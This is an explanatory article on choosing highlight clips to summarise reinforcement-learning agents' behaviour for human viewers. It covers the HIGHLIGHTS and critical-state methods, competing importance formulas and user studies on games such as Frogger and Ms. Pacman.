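# Choosing highlight videos to explain agent behaviour: why no single summarisation method suits all agents

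## Why people are shown clips of an agent instead of whole games

Policy summarisation shows people how a trained computer program behaves. Software picks a few short clips from recordings of the program at work, and a person watches them to judge what the program can and cannot do. Much of the research uses video games, which are easy to record and score automatically. The technique is part of explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make programs that learn by trial and error understandable to their users.

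### What the agent learns

A program of this kind is an *agent*. At every step, its environment, here a game, is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the agent's long-run reward.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Frogger, a game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and then hops between logs to cross a river and reach the lilypads. The frog can move north, south, east or west. The agent receives a reward of 5,000 for reaching a lilypad, −200 for dying and −1 for each step. It observes only what lies in each of the four directions, which can be empty space, water, a car, a log, a lilypad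 or the edge of the game.

Agents like these choose by *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and then following its policy. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

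Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and we count rewards only until the frog reaches a lilypad or dies. When the frog is on a log with a lilypad directly to the north, moving north is worth 4,999, which is 5,000 minus 1 for the step. Moving sideways along the log and then north is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4,999, or about 4,498. Moving south into the water is worth −201. The agent goes north, and the gap between its best and worst actions is 5,200. When the frog is on the grass at the start, ten safe moves from a lilypad and with no car near, setting off at once is worth about 1,931 and wasting a move first is worth about 1,737. A bad choice here lowers the value by less than 200.

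The agent learns these numbers by playing. Sequeira and Gervasio used Q-learning, in which the agent tries an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its estimate of that action's value slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Over 2,000 training games, these updates can spread the value of the lilypad back from the last log to the river bank, then to the road.

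Training leaves a table of at most 5,184 numbers, one for each of four actions in up to 1,296 states (six possible values in each of four directions). Anyone could read in the table that north beats west in some state, but it doesn't record why. As Sequeira and Gervasio put it, the reasons behind the choices get lost during learning, and delayed rewards make this worse, because an action can be essential without earning anything itself. The frog loses 1 point per step whether it crosses the road or dawdles on the grass, yet it can't reach a lilypad without crossing. Many agents are harder to explain than the Frogger one because they compute their actions with a neural network that takes in raw images, so they don't have a small table to print.

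### Why watching the agent play is not enough

The easiest alternative to explaining an agent's reasons is to give people its track record. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without causing an accident. The passenger still doesn't know which situations the car cannot handle.

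Watching whole games would reveal more about an agent than clips do, but it takes a very long time. Sequeira and Gervasio tested each Frogger agent for 2,000 games, and the best agent's games lasted 288 steps on average. Their videos show 21 steps in about five seconds, so one person would need about 38 hours to watch all of that agent's games.

Most of a full recording of an agent would be dull to watch. Huang and colleagues argue that in many tasks, most states lead to a similar outcome whichever action the agent takes. It hardly matters whether a car alone on a highway speeds up or slows down slightly, but its response matters a great deal when the vehicle in front slams on its brakes. Amir and Amir (2018) add in *HIGHLIGHTS* that people who have to watch a car spend an hour in traffic may give up or stop paying attention, and so miss the few moments worth seeing.

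Viewers of whole games can also miss rare events. If an agent makes a certain blunder in one game out of fifty, a viewer who watches ten games has an 82% chance of never seeing it. In more complex settings, no amount of watching would cover every situation. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, point out that even an experienced driver has probably never considered many of the situations a self-driving car might meet, such as a tyre exploding on the car ahead.

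Some experimental evidence suggests that watching unselected play misleads people. Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and then scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. Some clips came from the opening stretches of play, as if the person had simply watched until time ran out. Others came from HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects moments where the choice of action matters most. The odds of a correct choice were about twelve times as high with the HIGHLIGHTS clips.

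The opening clips misled viewers most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and viewers judged it less favourably for that. Nobody in this experiment watched complete games, though, so the result is evidence only against showing short, unselected clips. The argument against showing whole games is the hours it would take to watch them.

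### The summarisation problem

Amir and Amir compare their solution to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare. Those videos tend to show only a player's successes, but a fair picture of an agent has to include its failures too.

Their formal statement of the problem starts from recorded play, a long sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. The task is to choose from it a set

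$$T = \langle t_1, \dots, t_k \rangle$$

in which each $t$ is a run of $l$ consecutive states with their actions, $\langle (s_i,a_i), \dots, (s_{i+l-1},a_{i+l-1}) \rangle$. Each run is a *clip*, the set $T$ is the *summary*, and the number $k$ is the *budget*, which caps the time and effort a viewer must spend. A clip contains many states because a single one means little out of context: one second of a car's driving tells a passenger next to nothing.

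In their experiments, Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, so 200 states represented 50 simulated games. Sequeira and Gervasio mostly used four clips of 21 steps, which reduced 38 hours of Frogger to about 20 seconds.

The statement defines the form of a summary but not which summary is best. There are more than 10²¹ ways to pick four moments from 2,000 games of Frogger, and a *summarisation method* is a rule for choosing one of them. Amir and Amir name several criteria such a rule might use: how much the choice of action matters, how varied the clips are, and how often the agent meets the situation. These can conflict, since the moments that matter most may be rare or may all look alike. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) also allows the reverse problem, where there is no fixed budget and the aim is to find the smallest summary that meets some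 guarantee, such as covering enough of the possible states.

### Describing a policy and explaining a decision

Much research on explainable agents focuses on single decisions rather than overall behaviour. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatments. A *local* explanation might describe why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A *global* explanation would summarise the agent's overall behaviour by showing patients in different conditions and the treatment it would assign to each. People usually get a local explanation after the agent has made the decision, but they see a summary earlier, while they are still deciding whether to use the agent.

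Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers in much the same way, by whether they address a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. Thirteen of them summarise a policy with clips, a small literature in which a few studies have a lot of influence.

A summary shows relevant moments from which users can interpret the agent's behaviour, but it is not strictly an explanation, as Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge in a footnote about their own clips. A viewer who sees the frog hesitate on the middle strip of grass has to work out whether a car held it up or whether it avoids the river altogether. The same five-second clip fits both readings, and the software doesn't help the viewer choose between them.

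According to *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), the main weakness of showing clips is that people can watch only a limited number and must find the patterns themselves, and their conclusions depend heavily on which examples they see. If that is right, a method can choose only genuine clips and still leave viewers with a false belief about the agent.

### What viewers have to do afterwards

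Researchers judge a summary by what people can do once they have watched it, and they have set viewers quite different tasks.

The simplest task for viewers is to pick the better of two agents. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, they earned ten cents for each correct choice. The *ground truth*, the agent's measured performance, is its average score. But the task is coarse, since a viewer can rank two agents correctly and still be wrong about what either of them can do.

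Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether viewers understood an agent's *aptitude*, meaning its capabilities and limitations. They asked viewers where on the Frogger screen each agent spends the most time and where it needs more practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needs help. They compared the answers with the agents' records of time, deaths, levels and lives lost.

Other studies ask viewers to predict what the agent will do next. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, 2019) treat this as reconstructing the policy, so a good summary should let people work out the agent's actions in situations they have not seen. Predictions are easy to check against the policy, but Gyevnar and Towers (*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) object that viewers can sometimes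 guess the right answer, and that one action reveals little about an agent that needs hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal.

Viewers may instead have to state the agent's goal. Knowing the goal is useful. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) describes a passenger who is not frightened when a car brakes suddenly, because they know it drives defensively. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal, and one was rewarded for losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal. People who saw a short video of the agent in a similar situation were right 53% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With three other kinds of explanation, which used text or still images, accuracy was between 22.5% and 34.9%. The videos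 conveyed something about goals that the other formats mostly did not, though nearly half the answers were still wrong. Each video illustrated a single moment rather than summarising the whole policy, so the evidence for summaries is indirect.

Some tasks are closer to real use. Huang and colleagues asked people whether they would deploy an agent that plays Pong, and at which ball positions they would take control from it. Amir and colleagues suggest measuring how well a person works with the agent after seeing a summary. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently.

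Many studies also ask viewers to rate their confidence or understanding, but these ratings are a poor substitute for a task with a right answer. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, viewers comparing the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with randomly chosen ones, yet felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary think it sufficient because they cannot know what it left out. In the goal experiment by Towers and colleagues, people who called themselves confident or very confident after a video were right about 57% of the time. Only 55 of the 238 papers in the field that Saulières counted included a user study.

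Because there are so many tasks, a method that does well on one may do badly on another. Amir and colleagues expected this in 2019, and guessed that a person looking for an agent's blind spots would need different clips from a person choosing between two agents. How well a method works can also depend on the agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that two agents may behave alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects, so their summaries can look similar even if one agent is far more capable than the other. Sequeira and Gervasio tried eleven ways of choosing clips on three Frogger agents and found none that gave a correct picture of all three. That result may be peculiar to their game and agents, or it may be that no single rule for choosing clips can serve every agent.

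## Choosing clips where the agent's next action matters most

HIGHLIGHTS fills a summary with the moments when a wrong action would have the worst consequences for the agent. Amir and Amir compare this to driving. A driver who misses a turning in a city can usually take the next one and arrive at about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour, so a summary should show the exit. Admoni and colleagues still used a version of HIGHLIGHTS as their point of comparison in 2025.

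### How HIGHLIGHTS works

The algorithm scores each state by its *importance*, the highest Q-value in that state minus the lowest:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Torrey and Taylor had used this measure in 2013 for agents that teach other agents. The teacher can give only a limited amount of advice, so it must decide when to give it. In the Frogger example, importance is 5,200 on the last log before a lilypad and less than 200 on the grass at the start.

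HIGHLIGHTS runs while the agent plays. In the Ms. Pacman experiments, each agent played 50 games. At every step, HIGHLIGHTS computes the importance of the current state and compares it with a running list of the top $k$ moments. It adds every eligible state until the list is full. After that, a new state replaces the least important moment on the list only if the new state is more important. Suppose the list holds five moments with importances of 90, 70, 60, 45 and 30. A state with importance 50 replaces the 30, and the next candidate then needs an importance above 45.

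HIGHLIGHTS keeps the latest 40 states in memory and saves them as a clip ten steps after an important state. The clip therefore contains the 29 states before the important state, the state itself and the ten after it. To stop clips from overlapping, the algorithm waits 50 steps before considering another state.

That minimum gap can leave a clip with too low a recorded importance. For example, as a ghost closes in on Pacman, a state with importance 35 might enter a list whose lowest importance is 30. Eight steps later the ghost is right behind Pacman and importance reaches 90, but the algorithm skips this state because it falls within the gap. The clip may still show the escape in its last few states, yet its recorded importance is 35, so a duller moment with importance 40 can later push it out. The summary therefore only approximates the $k$ most important moments. Amir and Amir accepted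 a single pass through the games because it saves time and memory and lets the algorithm run during the agent's training. They note that it could just as easily work from a finished recording.

The measure also favours moments right beside a reward. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in two small Pacman scenarios the important states were those with Pacman directly next to the food, because eating it and moving away have such different values. The paper objects that such states are poor examples of what a player should aim for on the way. The earlier move that made it possible to reach the food may have a much smaller gap in value, since a player can usually correct a mistake there. The 29 states of lead-up help by showing viewers how the agent got into position.

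### Keeping the clips from looking alike

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state's importance separately, so a summary can show the same kind of event repeatedly. In Frogger, with Q-values like those in the example, all five clips could show the frog hopping from the last log onto a lilypad, and a viewer would learn nothing about how the agent crosses the road.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, instead compares the importance of each new state with that of the most similar state on the list. If the new state is more important, it replaces the similar one. Otherwise the list stays as it is. Finding the most similar state requires a distance measure, such as the Euclidean distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states.

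Suppose a list holds three moments, two ghost chases with importances of 100 and 90 and a power pellet with importance 40. A third chase then arrives with importance 95. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the power pellet and show three chases. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new chase with the chase it most resembles and keeps the more important of the two. The new chase would replace the one with importance 90 but not the one with importance 100, and the power pellet stays in the list in either case.

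The drawback is that the summary may leave out an important moment because it looks like another one. If an agent escapes a ghost in one chase and dies in a very similar chase, the summary may include only one of them.

### The two Ms. Pacman experiments

Amir and Amir tested both algorithms on their three Ms. Pacman agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In their version of the game, a pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. Eating a power pellet also briefly makes the ghosts edible, at 200 points each. Viewers passed a quiz on the rules, then compared pairs of videos with the score hidden. Both videos in a pair came from the same method.

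The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler methods. One showed the opening clips. The other showed five clips drawn at random from the whole recording, so it favoured situations that the agent meets often.

The results are odds ratios, which compare two methods by the odds of a correct choice, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The ratio was 12.09 for HIGHLIGHTS against the opening clips, but only 2.38 against random clips. If two-thirds of viewers chose correctly with random clips, a ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 83% did so with HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir class anything between 1.5 and 3 as a small effect. When each pair of agents was considered separately, the advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair with 400 and 2,000 games of training.

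Much of HIGHLIGHTS' twelvefold advantage reflects how bad the opening clips were. They made the best agent look reckless, and one viewer wrote that it had made "some risky turns which will end his play". Viewers of the opening clips tended to give a general impression, while viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips more often mentioned a skill they had seen, such as eating ghosts.

The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents, with an overall odds ratio of 3.06. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat random clips, with an odds ratio of 5.15. It improved on plain HIGHLIGHTS only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where the odds ratio was 4.2.

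Viewers' explanations suggest a reason for that last improvement. In the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, a ghost caught the agent with 200 games of training, while the agent with 400 games ate some ghosts. Many viewers mentioned one of these events, so a single clip of a death may have decided the comparison. The random clips could differ from viewer to viewer, but the other methods apparently had one fixed video for each agent. The responses of the 48 people who watched the same three HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos are therefore good evidence about those videos but weaker evidence about the algorithm, which might have selected a different clip from another 50 games.

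Amir and Amir also asked viewers which of two videos of the same agent was more helpful for judging its abilities. In the first experiment, viewers tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS to both simpler methods, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. The pattern was the same against random clips in the second experiment. One possible reason is that the best agent had more skills to show. It could lure ghosts, eat a power pellet and then chase them, which appeared in the HIGHLIGHTS video but not in the opening clips. The weakest agent had few skills, so any selection of its play looked much the same. The algorithm may also have chosen worse moments for the less trained agents because their Q-values were less accurate. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the same agents had both fewer skills and less accurate Q-values.

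### Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy

After each choice of agent, viewers rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The opening clips reduced confidence as well as accuracy in two of the three comparisons. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer compared with random clips, but Amir and Amir found no difference in confidence.

Conversely, when viewers compared the weakest agent with the strongest, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did but not significantly more accurate, perhaps because that comparison was already easy. Confidence and accuracy rose together only for the hardest pair.

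Later experiments with other agents had similar results. In *I Don't Think So*, viewers of videos that contrast two agents picked the better Frogger player far more often than viewers of separate HIGHLIGHTS videos, but the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) found only slight differences in confidence between groups that saw different summaries, although some groups understood the agents much better than others.

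### Critical states

Huang and colleagues developed a similar method, also in 2018, for a different decision, which is whether to trust an agent and when to take over from it. A *critical state* is one in which a few actions are much better than the rest. Their main definition compares the best action with the average one and calls a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

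Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. The left-hand side is the expected loss from choosing an action at random instead of the best one.

They also define critical states without Q-values. Some agents have a policy that assigns a probability to each action, and the *entropy* of those probabilities measures how evenly they are spread. A state is critical if the entropy is low, because the agent then nearly always picks the same action. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses entropy because its method produces no Q-values.

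Whether entropy is informative depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce an agent that picks one action almost every time, even when the choice makes no difference, and then every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that also rewards randomness, so that an agent acts at random unless doing so would reduce its reward. Even then, they found the Q-value definition more reliable.

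A person is meant to compare the situations the agent treats as critical with those they consider critical themselves. A self-driving car may wrongly treat an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, fail to treat a red light as critical, or recognise a critical situation but take the wrong action. Someone who notices any of these errors can refuse to use the car, or use it and be ready to take the wheel in the situations it seems to misjudge.

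Huang and colleagues used a Pong study to test whether people do notice. They made up the sets of critical states by hand instead of taking them from a trained agent, so that each set contained at most one error. They divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw one set, which was either correct or contained an omission, a mild false alarm, a clear false alarm or a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the agent wins 95% of its games. Everyone then said how much they trusted the agent, whether they would use it, whether it needed their help, and at which of six ball positions they would take control.

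Only the wrong action significantly lowered people's ratings of the agent. Omissions and false alarms did not. People who saw them took control slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Whatever the reason, viewers largely overlooked missing situations. Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still took control at a critical ball position, even though they had watched the agent do the right thing in a similar one.

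A second study used real agents, which steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated motorway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, the first once every 700 steps and the second once every 640, but the less trained agent failed in a few simple situations that the other had mastered. To choose clips, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of driving, kept the most critical tenth of the states, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical one from each group. The grouping helps avoid repetitive clips, as does the comparison with the most similar clip in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

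Sixty people saw either these critical states, randomly chosen states or one minute of continuous driving. Those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the less trained agent than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but most of the differences were not significant. People who saw critical states were also more willing to leave either agent in control, which may not be a good thing, since neither agent drove for long without crashing.

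### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state method both use the agent's Q-values to measure what matters. People viewing a summary want to see what matters in the game, and the agents that most need checking can be the ones whose Q-values reflect this least accurately.

A Frogger agent that died on the road in nearly every training game has hardly tried any moves on the river, so its Q-values there are still close to their starting values. If those starting values were equal, the gap between the best and worst Q-values on the river is small, and HIGHLIGHTS would choose clips of the road instead. Yet a viewer needs to see the river, because the agent has never learned to cross it. If an agent's Q-values were equal everywhere, every gap would be zero and no later state could displace an earlier one. The summary would then consist of clips from the start of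 play, much like the ones that misled viewers of Ms. Pacman.

Huang and colleagues consider a gap in the agent's critical states useful because it shows what the agent has failed to learn. But this helps only if viewers notice the gap, and in the Pong study they mostly did not.

Amir and Amir suggest judging importance without relying on a single agent, for instance by combining the values of several. *I Don't Think So* notes that Q-values from different agents may not be on the same scale, so it first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. Combining values helps only if some of the agents have learned the part of the game that the others missed.

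A more direct check is to measure what mistakes really cost. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that quick measures such as the gap between the best and worst action can be high in harmless states and low in dangerous ones, with nothing to indicate how often this happens. They define *true criticality* as the reward the agent would lose by acting at random for $n$ steps:

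$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

$R$ is the total discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with random actions for $n$ steps from $t$. To estimate how much the random actions change the reward, a program saves the game at step $t$, continues normally once, then reloads and continues many times with random actions inserted, and compares the average rewards. The result depends on how well the agent recovers from a mistake, but not on whether its Q-values are accurate.

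All this replaying is usually too slow to do while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues use the simulations to calibrate a quicker measure. They use both to estimate how many random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For one agent playing Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, the 5% of moments with the least room for error contained 47% of the agent's losses. The quick measure was inaccurate but still identified many of the dangerous moments. Someone preparing a summary has more time than someone supervising a live agent, so choosing clips by true criticality seems feasible for games that a computer can save and replay.

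### Best against worst, or best against second best

The formula also depends on the Q-value of the action the agent rates lowest, so it can fail even when the Q-values for the actions the agent normally uses are good. Amir and Amir warned that it might not suit domains with many actions, where an agent would never consider the worst one. Huber and colleagues had this problem when they applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural-network agents in the Atari version of Ms. Pacman.

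The earlier version of the game had at most four moves. The Atari version has nine: doing nothing, four straight directions and four diagonals. Some of these, such as "left" and "up-left", have the same effect in many parts of the maze, so an agent can settle on one and ignore the other. Two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions. When an agent has rarely tried an action, that action's Q-value is based on little experience and can be arbitrarily low. If it is the lowest of the nine, it makes the state seem more important than it is.

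Huber and colleagues replaced the lowest Q-value with the second highest:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \underset{a}{\text{second highest}}\; Q(s,a)$$

They also worked from a recording of 10,000 steps, ranking all the states by importance before choosing any, so that a less important moment couldn't block a more important one soon after it. Their program then went down the ranking and skipped any state that looked too much like one already in a chosen clip. People who watched these summaries later did better than people who watched random clips.

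The two formulas can disagree completely. For example, the Q-values of the three actions might be 10, 9.5 and −20 in state A, and 10, 4 and 3 in state B.

| Measure of importance | State A (10, 9.5, −20) | State B (10, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 30 | 7 |
| Best minus average | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Variance of the Q-values | 196.7 | 9.6 |
| Best minus second best | 0.5 | 6 |

The best-minus-worst formula ranks A far above B, and the best-minus-second-best formula does the opposite. If the summary had room for only one clip, the choice of formula would determine which state the viewer sees. The best-minus-average formula of Huang and colleagues also ranks A above B, as does the variance. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) uses the variance to find states where an agent in training should mostly stick to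 its best-known action instead of exploring.

Which ranking is better depends on what the viewer wants to know. In state A, the frog might have a car directly ahead, so that stepping left or right gives almost equal results but going forward is fatal. A clip of this moment shows whether the agent avoids disaster. In state B nothing terrible can happen, but only one action is really good, so a clip shows whether the agent can find it. The choice also depends on where the −20 came from. The number is well founded if the agent has been run over many times, but it may mean nothing if the agent has hardly ever tried the action.

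The newer formula has its own weakness when actions overlap. If "left" and "up-left" both lead Pacman away from a ghost and the agent has learned the value of both correctly, the best and second-best Q-values are equal. The importance is then zero, even if every other action ends in death. The formula works here only if the agent has neglected one of the duplicates. *I Don't Think So* nevertheless adopted it for Frogger, which has only four actions. On the last log before a lilypad, the newer formula would cut importance from 5,200 to about 501, because moving sideways only delays the reward. On the grass at the start, importance would stay at about 194, because every wasted move lowers the expected reward by about the same amount. The log would still rank higher, but its importance would be less than three times that of the grass instead of nearly 27 times.

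Researchers have not settled on a single formula. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still give the gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores as an example of how to label critical states. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, object that a large gap can mislead when several actions are about equally good, much as in the example of state A. They multiply the gap by a second number and rank whole runs of play by the average of the product.

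They tested several versions of that second number on runs collected throughout training, which included both good and bad play. One version measured how decisively the agent preferred a single action, the quality they had found missing, but it helped little. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 121 with this version and 117 with the gap alone. The version that worked best used the agent's own estimate of the state's value to measure how close it was to its goal. The five top-ranked runs then averaged a reward of 207 and took an average of 319 steps, while those ranked by the gap alone all reached the 1,000-step limit.

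These figures show that closeness to the goal helps to find successful runs, but ranking runs this way for a summary would tend to hide the agent's failures. Clifford and colleagues also found the ranking less informative for a fully trained agent, because nearly all its runs are of similar quality. For such agents, they suggest looking for the few most critical states within a single run, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already does.

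## Choosing clips by frequency, certainty, value and sequence

A gap between Q-values identifies moments when a mistake would have serious consequences. Sequeira and Gervasio also wanted to show viewers other moments, such as situations the agent rarely meets or has no settled way of handling. They call these *interestingness elements*, a term from data mining, and find them by computing statistics over the agent's whole history.

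The framework began in a workshop paper, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019). The paper divided the analysis into three levels: the task, the agent's behaviour in it, and combinations of the two. By 2020 the framework had more than a dozen kinds of element, including situations the agent had not met for a long time and situations where its predictions had been badly wrong. Sequeira and Gervasio used seven of them to make clips for their Frogger study.

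### What the agent records

As the agent plays, the software counts how often it visits each state, $n(s)$, how often it takes each action there, $n(s,a)$, and how often each next state follows, $n(s,a,s')$. Dividing the last count by the one before it gives an estimate of how the game responds:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

If the frog has jumped north from some state 900 times and landed in the same next state 855 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.95. The record also includes the agent's Q-values. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the highest Q-value in that state. Q-learning already produces the Q-values and the counters add almost no overhead, so the way the agent learns doesn't have to change.

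Someone has to decide which games to count. Training games show the difficulties the agent had while learning, whereas later games are more representative of the policy it ended up with. Sequeira and Gervasio counted 2,000 of each, but took their clips only from the later test games because they didn't want viewers to see mistakes the agent made while still exploring. As a result, the analysis can flag a situation the agent met only during training, but no clip can show it.

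The Frogger agents cannot tell empty road from grass, so one state can cover several different places on the screen.

### Frequent and infrequent states

In the Frogger study, a state was *frequent* if the agent visited it at least 15,000 times and *infrequent* if it visited it at most 150 times. Games lasted at most 300 steps, so 4,000 games contained at most 1.2 million steps, and each frequent state accounted for at least 1.25% of them.

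Clips of frequent states show how the agent typically behaves. For the best of the three Frogger agents, these states occurred on the road and among the logs.

Infrequent states are harder to interpret, because a clip of one shows where the agent seldom goes but not why. The agent may have explored that part of the game too little, it may have died there early on and avoided it since, or the situation may just be unusual. Sequeira and Gervasio give the example of a maze with places that are hard to reach and irrelevant to getting out. A clip of the agent in one of those places would use up part of the budget and teach viewers little about how well it solves mazes. In Frogger, one agent mostly crossed the road on the right and stayed on that side of the river, so its rare states had the frog on a log near the left edge.

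Counting visits only works if states recur. The Frogger agents each encountered between 194 and 390 different states. An agent that takes raw images as input may hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice, so almost every count would be 1. For such agents, Sequeira and Gervasio suggest training a separate model to estimate how familiar an input is.

### Certain and uncertain states

An agent that always does the same thing in a state is *certain* there, and one that spreads its choices over many actions is *uncertain*. The framework measures this by *evenness*, which is entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

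$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a} p(a)\ln p(a)$$

$N$ is the number of actions and $p(a) = n(s,a)/n(s)$ is the share of visits on which the agent took action $a$. The sum leaves out actions the agent never took.

If a Frogger agent uses each of its four actions a quarter of the time, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.386, and dividing by ln 4 gives an evenness of 1. If it goes north 97% of the time and uses each of the other three actions 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.168, and the evenness is about 0.12.

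Sequeira and Gervasio called a state certain if its evenness was at most 0.1 and uncertain if it was at least 0.85, limits that are both stricter than they may look.

| Shares of the four actions | Evenness | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | Uncertain |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.92 | Uncertain |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3%, 0% | 0.79 | Neither |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | Neither |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.12 | Neither |
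| 98%, 0.67%, 0.67%, 0.67% | 0.09 | Certain |

A state can count as uncertain only if the agent has used all four actions there. A frog at the roadside that goes forward half the time and back the other half is undecided in the ordinary sense, but the evenness of its choices is only 0.5.

Uncertain states are meant to show where the agent needs more training or should ask a person for help. Certain states are meant to show what it has learned well. However, the formula measures only consistency, so an agent that walked under the same car every time would have an evenness of 0.

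The measure fails when an agent nearly always does the same thing in each state, because no state then reaches 0.85. The Frogger agents would have had this problem if Sequeira and Gervasio had counted only the test games, in which the agents took the action with the highest Q-value. Most of the variety in the counted actions must therefore come from training. Suppose an agent visited a state 700 times while trying all four actions equally, and another 300 times after it had learned always to go north. The evenness is 0.92, so the state counts as uncertain, yet a clip from a test game would show the frog going north with no sign of uncertainty. Sequeira and Gervasio consider the training data an advantage because it preserves situations that were hard to learn. They add that one could compute evenness from the final policy or the Q-values instead.

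### Local minima and maxima of value

Another pair of elements compares the value of a state with the values of the states that have followed it. If $\mathcal{T}_s$ is the set of all next states on record, then $s$ is a

$$\text{local minimum if } V(s) \le V(s') \text{ for every } s' \in \mathcal{T}_s$$

$$\text{local maximum if } V(s) \ge V(s') \text{ for every } s' \in \mathcal{T}_s$$

HIGHLIGHTS compares the actions available within one state, but this test compares a state with its neighbours. In the earlier worked example, the last log before a lilypad has a value of 4,999. When the frog reaches the lilypad, a new frog appears at the bottom of the screen, where the value is about 1,931. The log is a local maximum because no state that can follow it has a higher value. The bottom of the screen is a local minimum because one step forward raises the value to about 2,146.

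The best Frogger agent had learned much the same pattern. Its maxima came when the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. Its minima came when the frog was in the bottom corners of the screen and at restarts, when a new frog appears after a death or a success.

Maxima are meant to show what the agent prefers, and they can expose a wrong goal. For example, one Frogger agent had learned to avoid the river at all costs, and its highest-valued state had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to the left, with no lilypad in sight. Minima are meant to show how the agent copes with situations it would rather leave, though it can end up in these situations through bad luck as easily as through bad play.

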